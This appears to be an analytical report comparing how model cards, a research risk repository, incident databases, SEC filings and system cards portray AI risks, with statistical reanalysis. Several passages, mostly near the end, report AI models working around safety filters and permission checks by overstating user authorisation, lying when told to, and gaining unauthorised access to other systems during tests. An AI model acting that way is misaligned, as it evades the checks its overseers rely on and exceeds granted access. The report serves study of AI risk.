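- who or what causes it (a human, an AI system, or other)
- whether it is intentional, unintentional or unspecified
- whether it arises before deployment, after deployment, or at both or an unstated time

A warning that fraudsters will clone voices would get the labels "human", "intentional" and "after deployment". A warning that a self-driving car may overlook a cyclist would get "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment". Many harms have mixed causes, as when a driver trusts a car's software too much and the software then fails. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, and they labelled 21% of the coded risks "other" because the source was mixed or unclear.

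Of the 1,725 entries, 1,480 (86%) could be coded by cause. One of the uncoded entries read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of what was dangerous about regulation.

Anyone who combines data sets should match subdomains by name rather than number. In the paper, fraud is 4.3 and cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has them the other way round. Matching by number could therefore put romance scams under cyberattacks and weapons.

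### Growth from 770 to 1,725 risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has published four versions of the repository. The last column below is calculated from its rounded figures.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added | Risks per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

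The additions add up to 1,870, more than the current total of 1,725. The December 2025 figure is the most likely to be too high, because the repository already had over 1,600 risks before that update.

Nine documents added in April 2025 supplied roughly a third of the repository's entries. If those documents happened to cover weapons or loss of control at length, the share of entries on those subjects would have jumped even if most researchers' views had not changed. Rao and colleagues compared 967 entries, apparently from before that update, so the current version could give noticeably different shares.

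An entry shows that an author named a risk, not that the risk is likely or that the author thought it was. The number of frameworks that mention a risk is a somewhat better guide than the number of entries to how widely researchers worry about it, because it doesn't depend on how finely each author divides the subject. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of frameworks, and risks from interactions between several AI systems appear in 7%. But a low figure can mean that a subject is new, and a high one can mean that authors have read each other's work. The team found 13 of the frameworks through citations, which is evidence that at least some authors have done so.

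### Where the two records overlap

The repository and the incident databases are not fully independent, because some frameworks in the repository draw on reported incidents. The December 2025 update added two of these: MITRE's list of chatbot risks, with its 135 incidents, and a framework that Li and colleagues based on 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents. If the repository and AIID both list dangerous medical advice from chatbots, both entries may come from the same news story.

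Other frameworks in the same update have no such connection. One analyses six catastrophic risks, including a sudden loss of control over AI, for which there are no past cases to count. The repository would look more like the incident databases if a larger share of its sources were incident studies, but that share could change without researchers becoming any better or worse at predicting harm.

Rao and colleagues' comparison used an earlier version of the repository, so the two incident-based frameworks cannot have affected it, although some older frameworks may also have drawn on news reports. Every entry in the repository lists its source, so anyone who repeats the comparison with the current version can remove the frameworks built from incidents and see whether the result changes.

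## What the comparison of the three sources found

Developers rarely warn that people might misuse their models. Misuse makes up 4% of the warnings in model cards but 22% of the incidents in AIID, and no reasonable correction to the figures closes that gap. It makes up 17% of the risks that researchers describe, which is much closer to AIID's share, although they too write little about fraud, the kind of misuse that AIID records most often.

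Rao and colleagues compared 37,401 warnings from developers, including repeats, with the 967 risks then in the repository and the 869 incidents that AIID held in January 2025.

| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
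| Malicious actors and misuse | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

In the table, 30% of developers' warnings would have to change domain to match the distribution of incidents, compared with 23% of researchers' risks. Developers and researchers differ more from each other than either group does from the incidents, as 45% of entries would have to change domain for their columns to match.

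### How much could be chance

The 22.4% share for misuse is based on 869 incidents, and a different sample of that size would have given a slightly different figure. Rao and colleagues therefore used the Miettinen-Nurminen method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each difference between two shares.

The method tries out many possible values for the true difference and keeps those that the data do not contradict. Suppose the true difference is δ. The method finds the two true shares, p₁ and p₂, that fit the data best while differing by exactly δ. It then calculates how far the observed difference d lies from δ, in standard errors:

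z = (d − δ) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] × N/(N − 1)}

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two collections and N is their sum. If z is between −1.96 and 1.96, δ stays in the interval. If zero is outside the interval, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Rao and colleagues preferred this method to an ordinary z-test because some of their shares are close to zero, where the usual formulas are unreliable.

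The paper shows the intervals only in a chart, but they can be estimated from its counts. Misuse's share of incidents is 16 to 21 percentage points higher than its share of developers' warnings, and 2 to 9 points higher than its share of researchers' risks. Misinformation's share of incidents is about 0.5 to 5 points higher than its share of developers' warnings.

These intervals cover only random variation. They do not account for mislabelled entries or for harms that journalists never reported, and either could matter more than chance.

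### Technical faults and bias

Rao and colleagues first conclude that developers concentrate on technical faults and bias, and that these concerns are relevant because the same two domains account for over half of recorded harms. The two domains do make up just over half, with 447 of the 869 incidents (51%).

It is harder to tell whether the concerns match. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" contains 35% of developers' warnings and 23% of incidents. These include a warning that a model handles texts longer than 128 tokens badly and an incident in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray. Both are failures of capability, but the developer who wrote the warning did not foresee anything like the accident.

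The match is more convincing for discrimination, where the classes are narrower. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation is the largest bias subdomain in both records, with 24% of warnings and 14% of incidents. For example, a model card's warning about stereotypes of women describes roughly what happened when Google's image search returned eleven rows of male CEOs.

Rao and colleagues also write in their introduction that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents, but their own counts contradict this. Those two domains together contain 35% of incidents, compared with 51% for technical faults and bias, and the largest single domain is discrimination and toxicity.

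### Societal harm, dependence and privacy

The second conclusion is that researchers write more than developers do about socioeconomic and environmental harm, overreliance and privacy. Rao and colleagues report that these risks appear nearly three times as often in research as in incidents, and over ten times as often as in developers' warnings, though the ratios differ widely from risk to risk.

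| Domain | Researchers' share relative to incidents | Researchers' share relative to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 5.1 times | 35 times |
| Overreliance and human agency | 4.7 times | 12 times |
| Privacy and security | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| All three combined | 2.8 times | 9 times |

"Nearly three times" is correct only for the three domains combined, and "over ten times" is slightly too high even for those. The claim is wrong for privacy and security, where the researchers' share is 12% and the incidents' share is 8%, a difference of about 1 to 6 points.

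Even that difference comes from only one half of the domain, attacks on AI systems. These attacks, such as tampering with a model to make it produce unsafe output, account for 5.6% of researchers' risks and 1.4% of incidents in AIID. Leaks of private information, the other half, make up 5.6% of the risks and 6.8% of the incidents. Developers seldom mention either, and only 2.6% of their warnings are about leaks and 0.2% about attacks. Rao and colleagues find this puzzling, since a model's design and training data directly affect what it can leak.

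### Misuse and misinformation

The third conclusion is that both groups of experts, developers and researchers, overlook malicious use and misinformation. For developers, the evidence is strong on malicious use, where they fall short by 18 points, but weak on misinformation. Researchers fall short by about 6 points on malicious use, 7 on misinformation and 10 on discrimination and toxicity. Rao and colleagues mention the shortfall on discrimination and toxicity only later, in their advice to researchers.

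The subdomains give a better account of what researchers miss.

| Subdomain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 2.4% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 1.2% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| False or misleading information | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
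| Lack of capability or robustness | 35.4% | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.3% |

Within misuse, disinformation gets almost as much attention from researchers as it gets in AIID. Researchers write far more about cyberattacks and weapons, and far less about fraud, where they fall short by 10 points (interval about 7 to 13). The surplus on weapons partly offsets the shortfall on fraud, so the total for misuse understates how much researchers' coverage differs from AIID's.

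The researchers' entries and the incidents also cover mostly different risks within AI system safety, although the category makes up a similar share of each (23% and 24%). In 202 of the 208 incidents in this category, a system did something badly, but less than a third of the researchers' entries here are about that. Another third describe systems that pursue their own goals, which account for 3 incidents, and 42 entries concern dangerous capabilities, which account for none.

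Because of these differences, developers' warnings match the incidents more closely than researchers' risks do when compared by subdomain, although researchers' risks match more closely by domain. To match the incidents, 31% of developers' warnings would have to move to a different subdomain, compared with between 44% and 49% of researchers' risks. (The range is due to 47 risks that the repository's coders gave a domain but no subdomain.) I would not make too much of the developers' closer match, because it depends heavily on the very broad subdomain for lack of capability.

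### Copied cards

Many risk sections are copies, so the 37,401 warnings are not all separate judgements. The article that Rao and colleagues cite for their method, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), deals with independent proportions. If a developer pastes one paragraph into fifty cards, the formula counts it as fifty pieces of evidence, and the interval is too narrow.

Dependence between warnings adds little uncertainty to the misuse gap, because most of the uncertainty comes from the much smaller set of incidents. If the warnings carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, the interval would widen from 16–21 points to about 15–22. The misinformation gap, however, could be due to chance if the warnings carried less information than about 1,500 independent ones, which is quite possible given that they come from 2,672 different texts.

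The same problem affects the repository more severely. Its 967 risks come from 43 frameworks, about 22 from each, and an author who worries about weapons may contribute several entries on them. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries per framework and ρ measures how much entries from one framework resemble each other, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 5.3, and the 967 risks carry only as much information as about 180 independent ones. The researchers' shortfall on misuse could then be due to chance, but chance would not explain their shortfall on fraud, because its interval would still run from about 6 to 14 points.

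Copying can also change the shares themselves, and no interval corrects for that. Rao and colleagues kept the repeats because the same risk or harm can also appear in several papers or news reports. The comparison with news reports is weak, because AIID had already merged 4,406 reports into the 869 incidents. A better argument for keeping the repeats is that fifty cards with the same warning belong to fifty models, and people who download any of those models can read it. Counting each of the 2,672 texts once would show how much the repeats change the shares.

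### Shares that must add up to 100%

If a developer adds ten warnings about bugs to a model card, the share of every other domain falls, even if the developer is just as concerned about fraud as before. Model cards are partly technical documents, so they should list many technical limits. A fairer test might leave out the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" and recalculate the shares of the others.

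| Domain, without system failures | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70.9% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| Misinformation | 16.3% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 6.4% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Privacy and security | 4.6% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Overreliance and human agency | 1.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 0.8% | 23.6% | 4.7% |

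The developers' shortfall on misinformation almost disappears, which is a good reason not to call it a blind spot. Misuse's share of the incidents is still more than four times its share of the risks developers list.

The ratio between two domains avoids the problem, because adding warnings about a third domain does not change it. Developers write one warning about misuse for every eleven about discrimination and toxicity. AIID has about nine misuse incidents for every eleven incidents of discrimination and toxicity, and the repository has about ten misuse risks for every eleven.

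The 9,668 cards with substantive risk text contain 1,493 warnings about misuse. Even if each warning came from a different card, only about 15% of those cards would mention misuse. That figure doesn't depend on how much developers write about anything else.

### Models and uses

A model card describes a model, while an incident report describes what happened when somebody used a system, which the developer often could not foresee. Many models on Hugging Face, such as a classifier that sorts customer reviews, would be of little use to a fraudster. Many incidents also involve commercial products, such as Google's image search, that have no model card on Hugging Face.

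CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of this objection. It found that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and warned that approaches focused on models can miss failures of human oversight and harms from integrating AI into a larger system. Even a perfect set of model cards would therefore leave out much of what AIID contains.

Developers can warn of a type of crime without predicting a particular one. The original proposal for model cards asked developers to list out-of-scope uses, and some developers foresee impersonation. One of the two most frequent misuse entries in the catalogue is "Impersonates individuals or organizations without consent".

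The best test of the objection is to look only at models that are obviously useful for deepfakes. Rao and colleagues' appendix breaks the warnings down by type of output. Misuse accounts for about 7% of warnings among models that produce something other than text, mostly images, compared with about 3% among models that produce text. Developers of image generators seem to think about misuse more, but 7% is still less than a third of the 22% in AIID. The large number of harmless classifiers and text models on Hugging Face therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

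A stricter test would match those models with incidents involving fake images, audio or video. It would probably widen the gap, because most such incidents are deliberate.

### What journalists cover

If journalists prefer stories about misuse to stories about other AI failures, AIID will overrepresent misuse. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges this in its February to April roundup, where it explains that deepfake scams are prominent among its new entries because they are prominent in reporting.

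If misuse made up only 4% of actual harms, a misuse incident would have to be about seven times as likely as any other incident to enter AIID for misuse to make up 22% of the database. Journalists' preferences could have an effect that large, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Many victims of fraud never tell anyone, out of embarrassment or because the sum is small, which lowers misuse's share of the database.

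The researchers' gap is smaller, so far less reporting bias would be enough to explain it. If misuse incidents were only about 1.4 times as likely as other incidents to enter AIID, that would account for the whole difference between 17% and 22%. So if scams get somewhat more press than other AI failures, researchers give misuse as a whole about the right amount of attention, though still too little to fraud.

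### Harm that has not surfaced yet

Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks researchers identify and under 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' emphasis as forward-looking. They argue that harm to whole societies takes longer to appear, and that journalists report it less because its effects are slow and hard to trace.

Later data still show few incidents in this domain in AIID. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three in any year. AIID uses its own categories, and it listed five of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026 (about 3%) under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. These included layoffs, the scoring of job applicants and disputes over rents set by algorithms. The 3% share is close to the one that Rao and colleagues found.

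This is weak evidence against the researchers, because some of these harms could not become incidents however serious they were. The repository has 27 risks under governance failure, 13 under competition between AI developers and 33 under environmental harm, which together make up 73 of the researchers' 175 socioeconomic and environmental risks. AIID had no incidents in any of these subdomains. Weak regulation and a data centre's electricity use are not specific events, so they do not qualify as AIID incidents.

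A weakness of this defence is that no count of incidents could refute it. A harm missing from AIID may not have happened yet, may be happening unnoticed, or may be one that researchers were wrong about. Employment statistics and electricity data could distinguish between these possibilities for some risks. For others, such as a gradual concentration of power, researchers would first have to specify what they expect to see and by when.

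### The shift towards fraud

Misuse has become the largest domain in AIID since January 2025. Malicious actors account for 35% of all reported incidents and 57% of those from 2025, according to an overview from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Of the 426 incidents in the misuse domain, 329 fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The next table compares these figures with two earlier classifications of AIID, one by Rao and colleagues and one from Mylius's tool, which appears on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page.

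| | Rao and colleagues | Mylius's tool | Tracker overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 869 | 988 | about 1,200 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 22% | 29% | 35% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Intentional | Not measured | 42% | 51% |

Part of the increase comes from the change of classifier. Mylius's tool labelled 119 more incidents than GPT-4o did, but found only 219 cases of discrimination and toxicity, compared with GPT-4o's 239. Adding incidents cannot lower a count, so the two classifiers must have labelled some of the same incidents differently, unless AIID had deleted records.

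The number of misuse incidents rose by 88. If 57% of the 119 extra incidents were misuse, as in the tracker's figures for 2025, they would account for 68 of the 88, and the other 20 would come from differences in labelling. The classifier would then account for about 2 of the 6 percentage points between the first two columns. This rough estimate suggests that most of the rise came from new incidents.

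If the tool stayed broadly the same, labelling accounts for even less of the later increase, from 29% to 35%. The database grew by about 230 incidents and the number of misuse incidents by 143, so roughly six in ten of the additions were misuse.

Fraud was also common in a separate count. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews reviewed 346 AIID incidents from 2025 and found that 132 (38%) involved fraud. The fraudsters used deepfakes in 107 of those cases. One woman in Florida lost $15,000 after she heard a fake version of her daughter's voice.

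Cybernews counted only fraud, while the MIT subdomain also includes plagiarism, blackmail and the creation of humiliating or sexual images of someone. A student submitting an AI-written essay would count in the same subdomain as a gang stealing a pensioner's savings, so a rise in the subdomain's share does not by itself show how much money fraudsters are taking.

In the MIT scheme, "intentional" means that the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. About half of incidents now have this label, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, the share of incidents involving fraud rose and the share due to lack of capability fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

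Other trends have changed more between versions. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline reported that both fraud and false or misleading information were rising each year, but the current one reports only the rise in fraud. The share of incidents that would count as high risk under the EU's AI Act is 26% on the repository's newer page, down from 35%. The database grew in the meantime, and scams may be less likely than other incidents to meet the Act's criteria. But a company called Arcola AI now runs the classifier, and the choice of model can affect the results. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time when it classified an incident repeatedly, and the least consistent did so 69% of the time.

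Fraud remains the most common kind of incident among the newest additions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 108 incidents that AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026. The largest group was impersonation for profit, especially fake investment opportunities.

The recent figures are in one respect a fairer test of foresight than the original comparison, because they cover incidents that happened after the model cards were published. Rao and colleagues compared model cards from July 2024 with everything in AIID, including accidents from years before most of those models existed. In 2025, misuse made up more than half of the incidents. Even the researchers' 17% looks low by comparison, although the repository has grown since.

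The mix of incidents is still changing. In the spring of 2026, AIID's editors noticed a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Their summer roundup had a category for agents that act on accounts, money or infrastructure. Some of these cases may belong in the category for AI that pursues its own goals, where researchers had placed 73 risks but AIID had only 3 incidents in January 2025.

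## A second test: company filings matched to incidents one by one

Allmendinger and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AI Model Risk Catalog, checked 1,901 incidents to see whether the company behind each one had warned of that type of risk in its reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A comparison of shares cannot show this. They found that in half of the cases the company had not mentioned the type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next report.

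This test is stricter than comparing one whole collection with another. It compares each incident only with reports from the companies that built or used the AI system involved, and counts a warning as advance notice only if the company published it before the incident.

### Why financial reports mention AI

Companies that sell shares to the American public publish an annual report with a section on risk factors. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires this section to cover "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Rousseau and McGowan, in *SEC Amends Disclosure Rules Regarding Business Description, Legal Proceedings, and Risk Factors*, explain that the rule leaves companies to decide what is material. But investors or the SEC can sue a company over misstatements and misleading half-truths, a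 pressure that a hobbyist filling in a model card does not face.

Warnings about AI have spread quickly under this rule. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic.

The American rule follows financial materiality, the principle that companies need to disclose only what matters to investors. Its defenders argue that harm to other people eventually hurts the company too, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Under impact materiality, companies should also disclose risks to the people they affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. If a company's hiring software ranks women too low, the financial principle calls for disclosure only if the resulting lawsuits could noticeably hurt the business,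 while the impact principle calls for it because of the harm to rejected applicants. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules require companies to apply both principles, known together as double materiality, but none of the rules' ten topics deals specifically with AI.

### How the matching works

The researchers began with the 9,001 incidents they had merged from three public databases. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the records and news articles for each incident, assigned it one of the repository's 24 subdomains, and identified the companies that provided or used the AI system.

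They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies and searched them for sentences that mention AI. The risk factor sections of the annual and quarterly reports contained 7,495 such passages, of which 2,367 named a harm. The model labelled those 2,367 using the same 24 subdomains. An incident and a passage match if they have the same subdomain. The model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages.

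Only 2,230 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC. Of these, 329 were excluded because the company had no suitable report before or after the incident. Each of the remaining 1,901 incidents has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Risk type in the reports before the incident? | In the next report? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
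| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

An incident also counts as eventually disclosed if the company reported it in a separate filing about current events, as happened in 22 cases.

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show the difference between a covered incident and a missed one. In the first, a student wanted help with homework and the Gemini chatbot told the student to die. Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work could create "risks related to harmful content", and it repeated the warning in the next annual report, so the incident is covered. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their income and press freedom. This incident is missed because Alphabet did not name a risk of that type in either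 report.

Counting the Gemini case as "covered" is generous. Alphabet's warning is one item in a sentence that also lists inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property, data privacy and cybersecurity. That sentence covers six of the 24 subdomains and applies to every product Alphabet makes.

A company's warning about a risk may have been prompted by something other than the incident that preceded it. In August 2023, a software glitch caused Snapchat's chatbot to post an unintelligible image to users. Snap's previous annual report had named no harm from AI, but its report that October warned that its AI products might not perform as intended. The new passage mentions a British regulator's data protection investigation into the chatbot but not the glitch.

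### Which harms companies disclose

The researchers grouped some of the subdomains into broader kinds of harm. System failures cover false or misleading information, lack of capability or robustness, and attacks on AI systems. Social system harms cover damage to the shared information environment, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Representational harms cover discrimination and toxic content that affect groups of people or society.

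| Kind of harm | Missed, all years | Missed, earlier | Missed, recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 33% of 796 | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Representational harms | 60% of 203 | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 98% of 169 | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies therefore disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms. The second category excludes job losses and worse working conditions, which are a separate subdomain where companies missed between 55% and 64% of incidents.

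Fraud is in between, with 42% missed. The sample is small: there are fewer than 100 matched incidents of fraud and cyberattacks combined. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, because scam reports often don't include a company name.

The overall share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because the number of disclosed incidents grew, from around 20 per quarter in 2021 to around 70. The number of missed incidents barely changed, at about 25 to 35 per quarter. Alphabet accounts for 165 of the 307 disclosed system failures from 2024 to 2026, and just a few general sentences in its filings cover them.

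### Could chance or a few companies explain the gap?

A company that lists many AI risks will cover many incidents of any type. If system failures happened mostly at such companies, and social system harms mostly at companies that list few, system failures would be covered more often even if no company treated the two types differently.

To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times. Suppose a company had ten incidents in one year, and it had previously disclosed the risk types of the six system failures but not of the four social system harms. Shuffling in effect keeps six disclosed and four undisclosed incidents but assigns the kinds of harm to them at random, so on average 60% of each kind would count as disclosed.

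| | Observed | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures previously disclosed | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms previously disclosed | 1% | 29% |

These figures are slightly lower than those above because they count only disclosure before the incident. Differences between companies and years could produce a gap of about 25 percentage points, but not the observed 61.

Within the 13 companies that had both kinds of harm, the disclosure gap was still 52 percentage points. Alphabet had previously disclosed 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Meta had disclosed 61% and 4%, and Microsoft 60% and 0%. Differences in openness between companies therefore don't fully explain the gap.

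Neither test can detect a problem with the labels, and the size of the gap depends heavily on them. Under the coding rules, the single word "inaccuracies" counts as disclosing false information, but Alphabet's statement that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" matches no subdomain. The researchers repeated the analysis with looser matching:

| What counts as a match | All missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
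|---|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

They prefer matching by subdomain, because under the looser rule a warning about a chatbot's mistakes would count as a warning about the decline of reliable news. That is a good reason, but the finding shows only that companies hardly ever name social system harms specifically, since many give vague warnings that could include them.

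### Who can make the company pay

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them lose money over it. When a product fails, customers leave or sue. A European whose data leaks has a legal right to compensation. But if the quality of public information declines, the damage is spread over everyone, and hardly anyone has a claim against a particular company.

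The result for fraud fits this account reasonably well. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose the money, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies also tend to add fraud to their reports late. When they had not disclosed the type of incident before a fraud occurred, they did so afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all harms.

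A smaller study by Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, offers some independent support. They checked whether 307 incidents from AIID appeared in the filings of 21 companies over the next twelve months. The companies described only four of the incidents specifically (1.3%), and reported a legal consequence of three more. These seven incidents mostly involved a formal legal process or an effect on the accounts, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. Severity of harm made no detectable difference to whether companies reported an incident, but seven cases are too few to rule out an effect.

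Other evidence fits less well. The Turkish news outlets were identifiable victims with a financial loss, yet Alphabet's reports did not cover the risk. Amazon had disclosed the risk type for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, although many of these incidents harmed the companies themselves. Amazon's annual reports named no harm from AI either before or after the warehouse robot's accident with bear spray, which put 24 of its workers in hospital. The researchers suggest that one accident is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. That may be true, but they did not measure what any incident cost, so their explanation could be made to fit any disclosure or omission.

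A simpler explanation is that companies copy a standard list of AI risks. Of the 972 first disclosures of a risk type by a company, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Only one company named cyberattacks and weapons at the end of 2022, but 45% did in the third quarter of 2026. So many companies are unlikely to have discovered the same danger independently. The two explanations could both be true, since lawyers drafting a standard list would naturally choose risks that lead to lawsuits. Matching the incidents to fines, court cases and share prices would help to distinguish them.

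Companies seldom add to their warnings about a risk after an incident. For 45% of the covered incidents they left the passage unchanged, and for another 44% they changed it without adding anything about the risk. Legal advice may contribute to this. *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, recommends that companies present risk factors as opinions about the future, without factual claims about past events.

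Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that regulators should fine companies for harms that currently cost them nothing, or that the rules should also require impact materiality. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Large fines would give companies a reason to name more types of risk, but might not lead them to describe what went wrong.

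### A lenient match and missing companies

A match by subdomain shows only that a company mentioned a kind of harm. The researchers checked 94 covered incidents and found that the matched passage described the harm in 89, but 43 of those descriptions were only general or were about a different system. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up. Tesla's reports are much more specific and describe crashes involving its Autopilot software. If a match required that much detail, well over half of all incidents would be missed.

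Matching by subdomain can also be too strict. In 2020 researchers reported that speech recognition systems from five companies got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This incident counts as missed because it is labelled as unequal performance across groups, a risk that none of the companies had named. But Microsoft's annual report had warned that data sets might "contain biased information", a sentence that was coded elsewhere as unfair discrimination. The two subdomains are as hard to tell apart here as they are in model cards.

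Most incidents are outside the study because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was private, had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. This gap may shrink as AI companies go public. In June, OpenAI took a first step towards selling shares, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

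Anthropic's prospectus is an exception to the pattern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries, a type of harm that companies in the study missed in 38 of 40 incidents. The prospectus also describes actual incidents, in which four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A company whose whole business is AI has more reason than Apple to tell investors about such risks and incidents. Other AI developers may therefore follow, but one prospectus is not enough to establish that.

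### Filings and model cards

Company filings and model cards have similar gaps. Both rely on copied, general wording and deal mainly with faults in the AI system itself, with little about harm to society. For instance, at most 2% of companies disclosed concentration of power as a risk at any time.

Model cards and company filings differ most on discrimination and crime. Bias was already a leading concern in model cards in 2022, while companies missed 85% of representational harms until 2024. Nearly half of companies now mention cyberattacks and weapons, which developers hardly ever warn of. Companies also often warn about intellectual property, over which artists and publishers can sue, but few model cards do. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because a company covers a risk type by mentioning it once, while the catalogue's shares depend on how often developers repeat a warning.

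Some of these differences are reasonable because the documents' readers need different information. An investor in Microsoft needs to know whether faulty AI could reduce the company's profits, but has little use for the maximum length of text that one model can handle. That limit matters to someone choosing a model to summarise medical notes, who learns nothing from a warning that algorithms may be flawed. Neither document is intended for people outside these two groups, such as the readers of the Turkish news sites.

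## What frontier laboratories' system cards add

The AI Model Risk Catalog contains almost nothing about the best-known AI systems, because it stops at July 2024 and covers only Hugging Face, where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their strongest models. These companies describe risks in system cards, long reports that they release with new models. System cards devote far more space than ordinary model cards to misuse and to what a model does on its own initiative. But they contain little about bias, and the misuse they cover is mostly weapons and hacking, not the fraud that is common in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

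### What a system card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is about 210 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser limits.

Much of the card assesses whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold.

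Other chapters report that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely to lie when instructed to, if the lie seemed harmless. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 cases in a million outputs.

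Results like these are much closer to the OECD's definition of risk than a typical catalogue entry is, because they include how often something happened and how serious the company thinks it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from August, goes further by breaking the danger from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) into eight main claims, most of which state a likelihood or a level of risk in words. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected "very unlikely". These ratings are less precise than numbers, but readers can still see when the company changes its assessment. The September card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, whereas Anthropic had previously called it very low.

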